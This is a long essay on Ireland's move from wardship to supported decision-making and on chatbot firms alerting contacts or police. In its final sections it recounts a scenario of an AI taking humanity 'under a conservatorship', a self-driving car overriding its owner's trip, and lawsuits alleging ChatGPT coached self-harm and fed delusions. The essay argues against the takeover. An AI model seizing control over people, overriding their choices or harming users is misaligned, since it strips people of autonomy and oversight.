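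The committee had no independent power, and the President of the High Court was responsible for decisions. The court had to act in the ward's best interests, as a "prudent, good and loving parent" would, according to the National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026). Some wards told the authority's researchers that they had needed permission to go on holiday abroad. Others managed their own day-to-day finances and said wardship had made little difference.

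Wardship could restrict people far more than their problem required. The Journal's *Ward of court system is 'inadequate, archaic'* (2018) reported a review's finding that some older people had become wards so that their assets could be accessed for Fair Deal, the state's nursing home scheme. A single-issue order, like those in the American Uniform Act, would have been enough to allow that access.

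### The tiers of support

The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 came into force on 26 April 2023. It presumes that adults have capacity and requires capacity to be assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to choose, weigh it, or communicate their choice. A person may therefore be able to choose a home but not an investment.

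The Act has three tiers of support. The last column shows what happened to the first 250 wards whom the court discharged.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How it begins | Wards discharged this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal support | The adult | | 33 |
| Decision-making assistant | The adult, with help to get and understand information | The adult appoints the assistant | None, because the court can't order it |
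| Co-decision-maker | The adult and a relative or friend, jointly | They register an agreement with the Decision Support Service | 22 |
| Decision-making representative | The representative | A court appoints one | 195 |

The Decision Support Service, a new public body, supervises co-decision-makers and representatives and investigates complaints. It also keeps a panel of professional representatives for people who have nobody else to represent them.

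A representative is in effect a guardian, but must follow the adult's will and preferences as far as practicable. Under wardship, decisions followed the ward's best interests.

### How a ward leaves

A discharge goes through these steps:

1. The ward, the committee or someone else with a sufficient interest applies. The court can also list the case itself.
2. A doctor assesses the ward's capacity, and a solicitor visits to ask what the ward wants.
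3. A judge declares that the ward has capacity, has it only with a co-decision-maker's help, or lacks it even with that help.
4. The judge discharges the ward. If the ward needs a co-decision-maker, the discharge takes effect once they register their agreement. If nobody suitable is available, the judge appoints a representative, who must decide jointly with the ward as far as practicable.
5. If the ward has a representative, a court reviews the ward's capacity again, at intervals of no more than one to three years.

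Researchers from the National Disability Authority watched 66 of these hearings, which lasted an average of 26 minutes. Twenty-six of the wards did not attend. Most of the others joined by video, and judges usually invited them to speak, but lawyers did nearly all the talking.

Judges took wards' wishes seriously. In one case, a psychiatrist and a social worker thought that a ward needed help with her money, but she repeatedly said that she didn't want any help. The judge pointed out that nobody had tested her ability to manage her money. He said the court's role was not to prevent "less beneficial" decisions, and discharged her without formal support.

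The judges were less careful about the powers they gave to representatives. The Act requires these powers to be as limited in scope and duration as the circumstances allow, but the orders generally appeared broad. One judge was uneasy about a request for specific powers because something unforeseen might arise. American judges give much the same reason for avoiding limited orders.

### Fifteen hundred wards left

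The High Court listed 2,173 adult wards when the Act came into force, but 277 of them had already died, so the actual number was 1,896. Another 166 people became wards afterwards because the Act let existing applications continue. By 30 November 2025, the court had discharged 250 wards and another 210 had died, leaving 1,602.

For most of the first two years, the court waited for applications. It received only 380 in 2023 and 2024, most of them from the General Solicitor. The court then began listing cases itself, and by November 2025 it had started 602 of the outstanding cases this way. One lawyer told the researchers that dragging people through a process meant to give them autonomy defeated the purpose of the Act. Another participant replied that the Act placed the duty on the court, and that its principles were there to protect wards, not their committees.

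The second view seems right. Ireland had promised every ward a review, but for two years most wards got one only if somebody requested it, and many relatives who could have asked preferred wardship. The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026) reported that the court managed more than €1.7 billion connected to wards and that some families were "terrified" of taking over. In August 2024, RTÉ reported a call for the new system to be completely suspended.

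The Irish Times' *Mother distressed that new law requires disabled son's discharge from wardship* (2026) describes one such family. A young man with profound disabilities lived at home and needed two carers at all times. His parents had been his committee for about six years. When he was discharged, the judge made his mother his representative for welfare and money and set a review of his capacity after three years. She now had to find an accountant and an investment adviser for his compensation payments as well as care for him. It is hard to see what he gained, since she was already making his everyday decisions and he could not make them himself.

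The Act did not say what would happen to anyone still a ward on 26 April 2026. On one reading, wardship would have ended that day, leaving some people with nobody who could pay their bills or consent to their treatment. Parliament avoided this with an amendment passed on 31 March. According to Mondaq's *Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the High Court can now extend the deadline case by case, and can do so a second time in exceptional circumstances. No extension can run beyond 25 October 2027.

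About 1,500 adults were still wards at the end of January 2026, the latest count available. To finish by the final date, the court would need to deal with about 71 a month, compared with 31 a month in autumn 2025. Each application takes six to eight months to prepare. Judges' time in court is probably not the main obstacle, because 1,500 hearings of 26 minutes come to only 650 hours.

If the remaining wards resemble the first 250, about 200 of them can make their own decisions without formal support. That estimate may be off, since the early cases weren't a random sample. But 33 people had lived under a finding of unsound mind until a court reviewed their cases and found that they had capacity.

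### Who speaks for the ward

Ava, the court's name for a woman born in 1996, has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. She became a ward in 2022 over the objections of her mother and half-sister. In 2026 the General Solicitor, as her committee, sought her discharge. The solicitor acting in Ava's name took instructions only from the General Solicitor and asked for a professional representative, although Ava reportedly wanted her father in that role. The High Court appointed a professional with power over her welfare, property and affairs.

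Ava's half-sister, who wanted to make the welfare decisions herself, appealed, arguing that Ava had no independent lawyer and that the order was too broad. The Supreme Court prioritised the case (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal potentially significant to wards of court*, 2026) and gave judgment in October.

The Supreme Court held that Ava, a ward, was not entitled to a separate lawyer. The law treats a ward as unable to instruct one, so her committee instructs a lawyer for her. But the committee must make sure, as far as possible, that the judge hears what the ward wants, according to the extracts in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026). The court also found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles and must hear the application for a representative again.

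Ava can't instruct a lawyer for the hearing on her capacity because the court has not yet decided that she has capacity. Britney Spears lost her lawyer in 2008 through the same circular reasoning. Requiring the committee to report Ava's wishes is an improvement, but if the committee disagrees with her, there may still be nobody to argue for her choice.

Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reported that Ms Justice Niamh Hyland, who gave the leading judgment, blamed a failure to carry out the Act properly and not "any inherent defect in the representational model itself". The United Nations committee on disability rights thinks the defect is letting one person decide for another.

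### The case for abolition

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold and use rights, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is the ability to make decisions, which varies from person to person. Guardianship law takes away some of a person's legal capacity because they lack mental capacity.

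In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee concludes that states must abolish substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides for the adult, and provide support instead. The ban covers partial guardianship and the loss of legal capacity for a single decision. Offering support while keeping guardianship is "not sufficient to comply with article 12".

The committee argues that capacity tests discriminate, because courts apply them to disabled people and leave everyone else free to make foolish decisions. A good example is the American woman who stayed under guardianship because she might eat sweets despite her diabetes. The committee also doubts that anyone can assess the inner workings of another person's mind accurately enough to justify taking away rights.

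The committee makes the strongest objection to procedural safeguards. A fair hearing, a good lawyer and a yearly review make a court less likely to put someone under guardianship who doesn't meet the legal test for it. But the committee objects to guardianship even for people who do meet the test. In its view, better procedure can't justify it, just as a fair trial can't justify punishing someone for something that should not be a crime.

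Article 12 does require safeguards. Under its fourth paragraph, measures relating to the exercise of legal capacity must:

- respect the person's rights, will and preferences
- be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence
- be proportional and tailored to the person's circumstances
- "apply for the shortest time possible"
- be subject to regular review by an independent and impartial body

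The committee reads this as a list of protections for people who receive support, while Ireland reads it as allowing substituted decision-making under the same protections. The time limit favours Ireland's reading, because there is a strong reason to limit how long a person can be overridden, but little reason to limit how long they get help they want. However, the paragraph doesn't mention guardianship, and a supporter can also become controlling, so the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

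When Ireland ratified the convention in 2018, it reserved the right to keep substituted decision-making where appropriate and with safeguards. In August 2026, it told the UN that it would maintain this reservation, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). The National Disability Authority, the state's adviser, accepts that the new system probably falls short of Article 12 as the UN committee interprets it.

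### What would remain after abolition

Some people can't express a will about a particular decision. Eleven of the 27 wards in the authority's interview study could not take part even with help, so the researchers spoke to their committees. The UN committee says that where a person's will can't be determined, others should act on the best interpretation of it. That is a better instruction than "best interests" for someone who once had views about medical treatment, but it gives little guidance on how to invest compensation for a man who has never been able to express a view about money. Someone must make that decision for him, and a different person should check it.

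The two sides are therefore closer on these cases than they appear. They disagree more about people whose clearly expressed wishes put them in danger, such as R., the man with dementia in Maine who planned to drive to Michigan. The UN committee defends a right to take risks and make mistakes. Defenders of guardianship reply that R. could not understand the risk, so respecting his stated wish would not have protected his autonomy.

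Support can also be a way of controlling someone. The employee who won over Connie, the widow in the California training slides, could become her chosen supporter and steer her into giving him money. The UN committee requires protection against undue influence. But if Connie insists on making the payment, someone needs the power to stop it, at least until a judge can find out whether the wish is hers. Ireland deals with part of this problem by making co-decision-makers register and allowing five weeks for objections.

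Abolishing a legal power may also leave people under the same control with fewer procedural safeguards. HL, the autistic man in England, had no order to challenge because his hospital never needed one. In Ireland, the 2015 Act gave the High Court no power to make new detention orders for wards. Some people still needed secure care, so judges began using the court's inherent jurisdiction, which comes from the constitution and has no detailed statutory procedure. Lawyers and officials called the growth in such cases "astronomical". Six of the people the researchers saw discharged remained detained under this power. One participant, who did not want to defend wardship, said it had at least offered some clarity and oversight.

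The reply justifies keeping some power to decide for others, but not using it for 78 per cent of the people leaving wardship. In the hearings that the researchers watched, five of the 49 people who got a representative could have made decisions jointly with a co-decision-maker, but nobody was available to be one. The Act requires co-decision-makers to be unpaid relatives or friends, although it allows paid representatives. If the same proportion applied to all 195 people with representatives, about 20 of them needed only a co-decision-maker, nearly as many as the 22 for whom the court approved one. Paying professionals to be co-decision-makers would move Ireland closer to Article 12, even if it kept representatives.

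### Evidence on supported decision-making

The Irish study offers little evidence on whether supported decision-making improves people's lives. Only five of its 27 participants had completed their discharge, and only two people gave second interviews. Those who had left wardship spoke of freedom and living more independently, but some were anxious about making decisions that others had always made for them. These accounts are good evidence of how discharge felt, but they don't show whether people later lost money, went without treatment or came under a relative's control.

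Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell reviewed the wider research in *Supported Decision-Making* (2013) and found too little evidence to tell whether the practice empowered disabled people or exposed them to manipulation. Individual successes such as Joshua Strong's in Maine are not enough to settle the question.

More discharges alone won't fill the gap, because so few former wards use co-decision-making. Only nine had a registered agreement by January 2026. Researchers could compare people who have these agreements with those whom judges thought able to decide jointly but who got a representative because they had no suitable relative or friend. The two groups would have similar capacity but differ in whether they had someone they trusted, which might matter more than the legal arrangement.

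## Chatbots that alert parents, contacts or the police

Irish judges appoint people to help an adult make decisions or to make decisions on the adult's behalf, but some technology companies have taken on a protective role without being appointed. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, scans conversations for signs of danger. Depending on what it finds, it may restrict the user's account, alert a relative or friend, or report the user to the police.

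This is a form of protective authority, the power to act on or for a person, for their protection, without needing their consent each time. It is much narrower than guardianship because OpenAI can't decide where anyone lives or spend their savings. A police report also differs in purpose because it mainly protects other people from the user.

### What OpenAI can do to a user

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. If the estimate is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. This version limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay.

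OpenAI emails the user about the change. An adult can reverse it by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI then stops estimating that person's age. An adult who doesn't want to send either stays restricted. As in many American restoration cases, the restricted person has to prove that the restriction should end.

The software can also mistake a teenager for an adult and remove the protections. OpenAI warns a linked parent beforehand, but only the teenager can correct the mistake, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

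Parents get alerts only if they and the teenager have agreed to link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an alert can follow either signs of a serious risk of self-harm or a ban for conversations about acts of violence. Trained reviewers check the conversation first, and the parent can't read it. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

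Since May 2026, adults using ChatGPT have been able to name one trusted contact, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of suicide that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT displays a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact. Staff then review the conversation. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that no review will happen without this notice. The alert gives only the general reason and asks the contact to check in. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

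On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also give more cautious answers to anyone whose recent chats contained warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to apply the stricter limits to suspected minors even without such signs.

| Intervention | Who agrees to it beforehand | What the user can do about it |
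|---|---|---|
| Alert to a trusted contact | The adult and the contact | Remove the contact at any time |
| Alert to a parent | The teenager and the parent | Unlink the accounts |
| Restricted version for suspected minors | Nobody | Prove their age |
| Ban for planning violence | Nobody | Appeal to OpenAI |
| Report to the police | Nobody | Nothing that would take the information back |

A user who accepts OpenAI's standard terms of service at sign-up has not chosen whom the company may alert, or about what. Naming a trusted contact is much closer to real consent, and resembles naming a guardian before becoming ill. The teenager's consent is somewhere in between, since a parent may have insisted on it.

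### From a chat to a criminal sentence

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and where she went. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean news report.

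OpenAI detected the danger, reviewed the conversation and told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida, who arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring. His lawyer said he had never owned any guns.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's part of this process. Software first flags conversations, partly with classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

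The table applies the safeguards of guardianship law to each step. "None stated" means that OpenAI's statement mentions none.

| Step | Independent decider | Notice to the user | Way to contest it | Limit | Record | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags a chat | No | General policy only | None stated | None stated | Internal | None stated |
| Staff review it | No | None stated | None stated | Restricted access to user data | Internal | None stated |
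| OpenAI bans the user | No | Yes | Appeal to OpenAI | Breach of its rules | Internal | None stated |
| OpenAI tells the police | No | None stated | None stated | Imminent and credible risk to others | Internal | Not applicable |
| A court hears the case | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a lawyer | Criminal law | Court file | Probation ends after eight years |

OpenAI alleges the danger, assesses it, decides what to do and acts, so one company holds all four roles that a guardianship case is supposed to divide. Nobody outside the company examines the evidence until the police have the user's name. The Florida man then had a judge and a lawyer, but someone the police visit and don't charge may never get a hearing to show that the company was wrong.

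The lack of advance notice in that row is justified, because warning a suspected killer before telling the police would be dangerous. But that danger is no reason never to tell a harmless user afterwards that the police were alerted.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users is in danger. The detector catches 90 per cent of these 1,000 people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000. It flags 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 8 per cent of its flags are right.

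Human review helps filter out wrong flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The last column repeats the calculation for a much rarer danger, such as a planned murder.

| Of 1,000,000 users | 1 in 1,000 is in danger | 1 in 100,000 is planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 9 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 0.09% |
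| Correct alerts after human review | 810 | 8 |
| Wrong alerts after human review | About 500 | About 500 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 62% | 1.6% |

The same software and reviewers could therefore be good enough for alerts about suicide but not nearly good enough for reports to the police. Reviewers also wrongly dismiss some of the alerts. In the first column, they dismiss alerts for 90 people whom the software had correctly identified, so 190 of the 1,000 people in danger get no alert.

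The first column is fairly realistic about how often people talk of suicide. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Not all of them were in immediate danger, and some people in danger presumably never mentioned it.

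ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time. The hypothetical detector would flag about 8.7 million of them, far too many for a small team to review carefully. OpenAI must therefore be using a narrower filter, which would produce fewer false alarms but probably miss more people.

OpenAI made more than 200 police reports between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every four million weekly users, based on the 2025 user count. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline. The low number suggests a strict test for reporting users, but we can't tell how many of those reported were dangerous.

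OpenAI already publishes more detail about government requests for user data than about its own referrals to the police. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be a useful check only if it included how many referrals the police found justified and how many appeals against bans succeeded.

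### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but management decided against it, The Decoder reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the user and told nobody outside the company.

In February 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge that killed eight people and injured 27 (Van Dort, 2026, *Closing the Reporting Gap*). OpenAI then discovered that the killer had opened a second account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

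Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that staff had not found credible and imminent planning, which was the test at the time. OpenAI has since loosened that test, so a user need not mention a target, a method and a date. She said the company would report the account if staff found it now.

The original test was for imminent danger, and it may have failed because the attack came about eight months after the ban. Nobody knows whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But the ban did not make the people around the user any safer, and they had no way of knowing there was anything to worry about.

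Speed is also a good reason to let a company act before a court does, because a person who is thinking of suicide tonight can't wait for a hearing. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alarm parents needlessly, but argues that this is better than staying silent. If missing a suicidal child is 20 times as bad as worrying a parent needlessly, an alert is worth sending whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Even the invented detector's unreviewed flags would be right more often than that.

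In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a separate lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions and helped her plan to kill her husband.

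These lawsuits mainly allege that ChatGPT made the danger worse, so they support quicker alerts less than they may seem to. The most direct remedy is to change ChatGPT's answers, because reporting more users without doing so could leave the cause in place.

### Anthropic and a threat made in anger

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. On 24 November 2026, a man in Namyangju, South Korea, threatened in a chat with Claude to bomb the company's headquarters. Anthropic contacted the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help. The police traced his internet address and searched his apartment on 2 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026).

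The police found no explosives and decided he was not dangerous. He told them that Claude's answers had made him angry and that he was swearing at it as a joke. They were still considering whether to charge him. The search came eight days after the threat, so the alert might have been too late if he had been serious.

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose personal information if it reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. As IBTimes UK describes it, this test is broader than OpenAI's because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The consultant Brinsa (2026) complains in the essay *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for its reports to the police.

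Anthropic was also the target of the threat, so it had a stake in the decision. Any business would report a bomb threat against its own offices, and Anthropic may have been right to do so. But a threatened company is badly placed to judge whether an angry customer means what he says.

Other reports have had more serious consequences for users. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a Florida woman faced a second-degree felony charge after Anthropic reported violent ideas she had shared with Claude.

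The main argument against such reports is that people may stop confiding in chatbots. Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious when OpenAI revealed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might call the police. Chats generally lack the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer, as The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* notes. A man who fears his own violent thoughts might therefore get less help if he thinks describing them could bring the police.

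OpenAI seems to accept this argument in cases involving suicide. In 2025 it said that it did not automatically refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says that the company was considering an exception for teenagers if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

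An alert can also make things worse if the person who receives it is harming the user. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent is violent, and an adult's trusted contact may have become controlling since the adult chose them. Keeping the conversation private reduces this risk, but the parent or contact still learns from the alert that the user has been talking to someone.

### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people some protection against decisions made by software. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way.

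The company may use such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

Of OpenAI's interventions, the age estimate is the most likely to fall under Article 22, because the move to the teenage version appears to be automatic. But the effect on the user may not be significant enough for the article to apply. An adult who loses some kinds of roleplay for a day would have a weak case. The case would be stronger for someone who needs the full version for work and can't pass the identity check. If Article 22 applies, a second automated check by Persona would not be enough, because the user could ask for a person to review the decision. OpenAI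 gives an email address for objections to its use of data for age prediction.

Alerts and police reports mostly fall outside Article 22, which covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, because OpenAI's staff review them first. But a reviewer who approves whatever the software flags should not count as a real check. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score could itself be a decision under Article 22 if lenders relied on it heavily. A user could try the same argument about a classifier whose flags reviewers almost always accept, but would need figures on how often reviewers reject them.

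Article 22 is also weaker than the safeguards in guardianship law. The person who intervenes can be an employee of the same company, although the user may then complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The article doesn't set an end date for a restriction. And it can't help anyone harmed because the software failed to flag a user, as the killer's victims in Canada would have been if the first account had gone unnoticed.

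### People with cognitive impairment

Protective software matters most for people who might in other circumstances have a guardian. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment, most of them over 60, used AI systems such as medical question-answering assistants and health apps. Doctors had classed 22 as mildly impaired, 12 as moderately and 11 as severely. The researchers interviewed 31 of the participants directly and relied on caregivers for the other 14.

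Many of the systems limited what they told users or required someone else's approval. One man with mild impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the system required a second person's face recognition. Some health apps sent abnormal readings to a caregiver as well as the user. Others cut off long conversations or told users to ask a doctor.

Caregivers generally liked these features, but almost all the mildly impaired users found some of them a burden. One complained that he had to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. Another learned that the system was recording him and no longer dared to say everything, which is some evidence that monitoring makes people less open.

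The researchers heard few complaints about severely impaired users, but every account of those users came from a caregiver. One caregiver said of a woman in her care that she "just does whatever she's told". Meng and colleagues warn against treating this as approval, because she may have been unable to object, grown used to the restrictions, or had a caregiver who handled the difficulties for her. English judges face the same problem when a care-home resident seems content.

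One moderately impaired man did welcome the restrictions. He said he would once have been angry about getting so little information, but it now suited him. The study therefore supports fitting protection to the person, as a limited guardianship order does. It doesn't show whether the restrictions prevented any harm, because it relied on people's accounts of their experiences and didn't compare outcomes with and without the restrictions.

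Meng and colleagues suggest that systems could adjust the level of protection as a user's abilities change, and that users should be able to say which decisions they can make alone. The signals a system might use include slow replies and changes in how the person interacts with it. But a slow reply can come from arthritis as well as confusion, so software that relied on reply speed could take decisions away from someone whose only difficulty was typing.

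## Granting an AI protective authority: appointment, scope, counsel and time limits

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to act on a danger they saw in a user's chats. A court could instead give an AI protective authority over one person, after a hearing and with fixed powers. No American court seems to have done this, and under present law an AI could not itself serve as guardian.

### Who can be a guardian

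Under the Uniform Act, a guardian is a "person" whom a court appoints. The version in the Hawaii Legislature's 2023 bill defines a person as an individual, an estate, a business or nonprofit, a public body or any "other legal entity". A company can therefore be a guardian, but software can't be one unless a legislature or court first makes it a legal entity.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists bans on legal personhood for AI in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's dates from 2022, North Dakota's from 2023 and Utah's from 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed that state's ban in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars any "governmental entity"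 from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. A Utah judge who made an AI a guardian would presumably break this rule, because a guardian owes legal duties that only a legal person can owe.

An Ohio bill would stop anyone from giving an AI power of attorney, FindLaw reports. Its sponsor wants to keep AI from making financial and medical decisions for people, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*.

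The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature and too categorical. The objection matters less for guardianship than for other questions about AI, because a court needs a guardian it can question, fine and order to repay money. A court could send April Parks, the Nevada guardian, to prison and order her to pay restitution, but software has no money or liberty to lose. If the company that runs the software is the guardian, the court can hold the company responsible without deciding whether an AI is a person.

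### What a guardian may leave to software

The Uniform Act lets a guardian delegate a power to an agent if a prudent guardian would do the same. The guardian must choose the agent carefully, set the terms, monitor the work and correct any mistakes. By accepting, the agent submits to the court's jurisdiction, which software can't do. The software's supplier is therefore probably the agent if it accepts the power. Otherwise the software is only a tool, and the guardian is responsible for whatever it does.

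The difference affects who is liable when something goes wrong. A guardian who has chosen and monitored an agent properly is not liable for the agent's decisions. If a daughter delegates bill-paying to a software company and the software empties her mother's account, the mother may therefore have to sue the company rather than her daughter. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California law under which neither the daughter nor the company could argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

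The Act bars a guardian from delegating every power, but this limit is weak because the Act also provides for notice to relatives when a guardian delegates "substantially all" powers, which implies that such delegation is allowed. A company acting as guardian could therefore leave nearly every decision to a software supplier. An employee who oversaw 1,000 wards and worked 1,800 hours a year would have less than two hours a year for each. The guardian's duty to visit regularly and know the ward personally would probably limit automation more than the delegation rule does.

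### AI proxies for medical decisions

Research on AI proxies has mostly looked at people who can still decide for themselves. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI to choose for them whether doctors should try to restart their heart. They entered their preferences and then worked through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed. Participants and the AI agreed 86.7 per cent of the time.

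Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The comparison favours the AI, because the participants had just told it what they wanted, whereas a relative may have to guess years after the last conversation. Some choices may also be easy to predict from the scenario alone. If 80 per cent of people with weeks to live would refuse resuscitation, an AI that always refused it would match 80 per cent of them without knowing anything else about them. A better test would record people's choices, wait a few years, and compare the AI's predictions with a relative's and with those of a simple rule such as always refusing.

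Still, six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. For people like them, the alternative to an AI may be a stranger from a public agency. Some participants wanted the AI to act as a proxy whose decisions a human had to approve, and others saw it as a way to think through their own wishes or to defend those wishes later.

Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, presents the strongest case for an AI proxy. Brad, a fictional novelist in Maine, has lived for decades with an AI companion called Amer. He cut off his parents and brother long ago, and all three are dead. His hands tremble and he forgets words. He wants Amer to make his medical decisions if he no longer can. Amer has 28 years of records of what he thinks and wants, more than any human guardian could have.

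Cheong rejects marriage between people and AI, but accepts that legislatures could let AI systems perform particular functions in medical decisions under strict conditions. The main worry is that the company that sells Amer can change the companion's personality with an update or shut it down. Brad also has no in-laws or close friends who might notice if Amer's choices began to suit the company. Isolated people like Brad most need an AI proxy, but they also have the fewest people to check its decisions.

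It would be safer to use Amer as a source of evidence. Under the Uniform Act, a guardian must normally make the decision the ward would have made. A human guardian who had never met Brad could learn from Amer's records what Brad had said about hospitals and dying before deciding. Brad would get most of the benefit of Amer's memory without giving its manufacturer power over his treatment.

### A conservatorship over humanity

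In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) extends the idea from one lonely man to everyone. He imagines an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do a wide range of human tasks, that makes better decisions than any person and acts in humanity's interests. It would place the human race "under a conservatorship for our own good". People could insist on deciding for themselves and live worse, or submit and live well without freedom. Krook argues against submitting because he thinks nothing can make up for the loss of autonomy. He uses Britney Spears's conservatorship to show how that loss feels.

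Before appointing a guardian, a court must find that an adult can't meet essential needs even with support. Whether someone else would choose better makes no difference. Krook writes that the AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over, because people would make worse decisions, but that reason doesn't meet the legal test. A good financial adviser could manage most people's savings better than they do, but no court would give her control of their money for that reason. Similarly, a woman who makes sound decisions nine times in ten doesn't become incapable when a company releases a machine that makes them 99 times in 100.

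The Uniform Act also counts "technological assistance" as support. An AI good enough to make decisions for someone should usually be good enough to explain the choices to them, so better AI should leave fewer people eligible for guardianship. This is an inference from the wording of the test, and it doesn't hold for people who can't use an explanation, such as someone with advanced dementia.

Even a lawful guardian may not simply impose the best decision. Krook describes a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because of bad weather. A guardian would have to start from what the ward would choose, and could override that choice only if it would cause unreasonable harm. Driving slowly through the rain to see a best friend would probably not cause such harm.

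Krook is more convincing about what he calls de-skilling. People who leave decisions to AI may lose the ability to make them, and eventually meet the legal test for incapacity. He cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Thinking less critically is much less serious than incapacity, and less careful people may simply trust AI more. But wards already face a similar problem, since someone whose guardian pays all the bills gets no practice at paying them. If an AI's help had caused the incapacity, a judge could treat practice at making decisions as a less restrictive alternative.

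His comparison also leaves out the most worrying difference, which is that the people in his scenario give up their decisions one at a time and by choice. Nobody files a petition, holds a hearing or sets a date for getting the decisions back. Spears could at least ask a judge to end the court order. Procedural safeguards only work when someone has to ask for the power, so they would do little against a gradual handover.

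### Appointment
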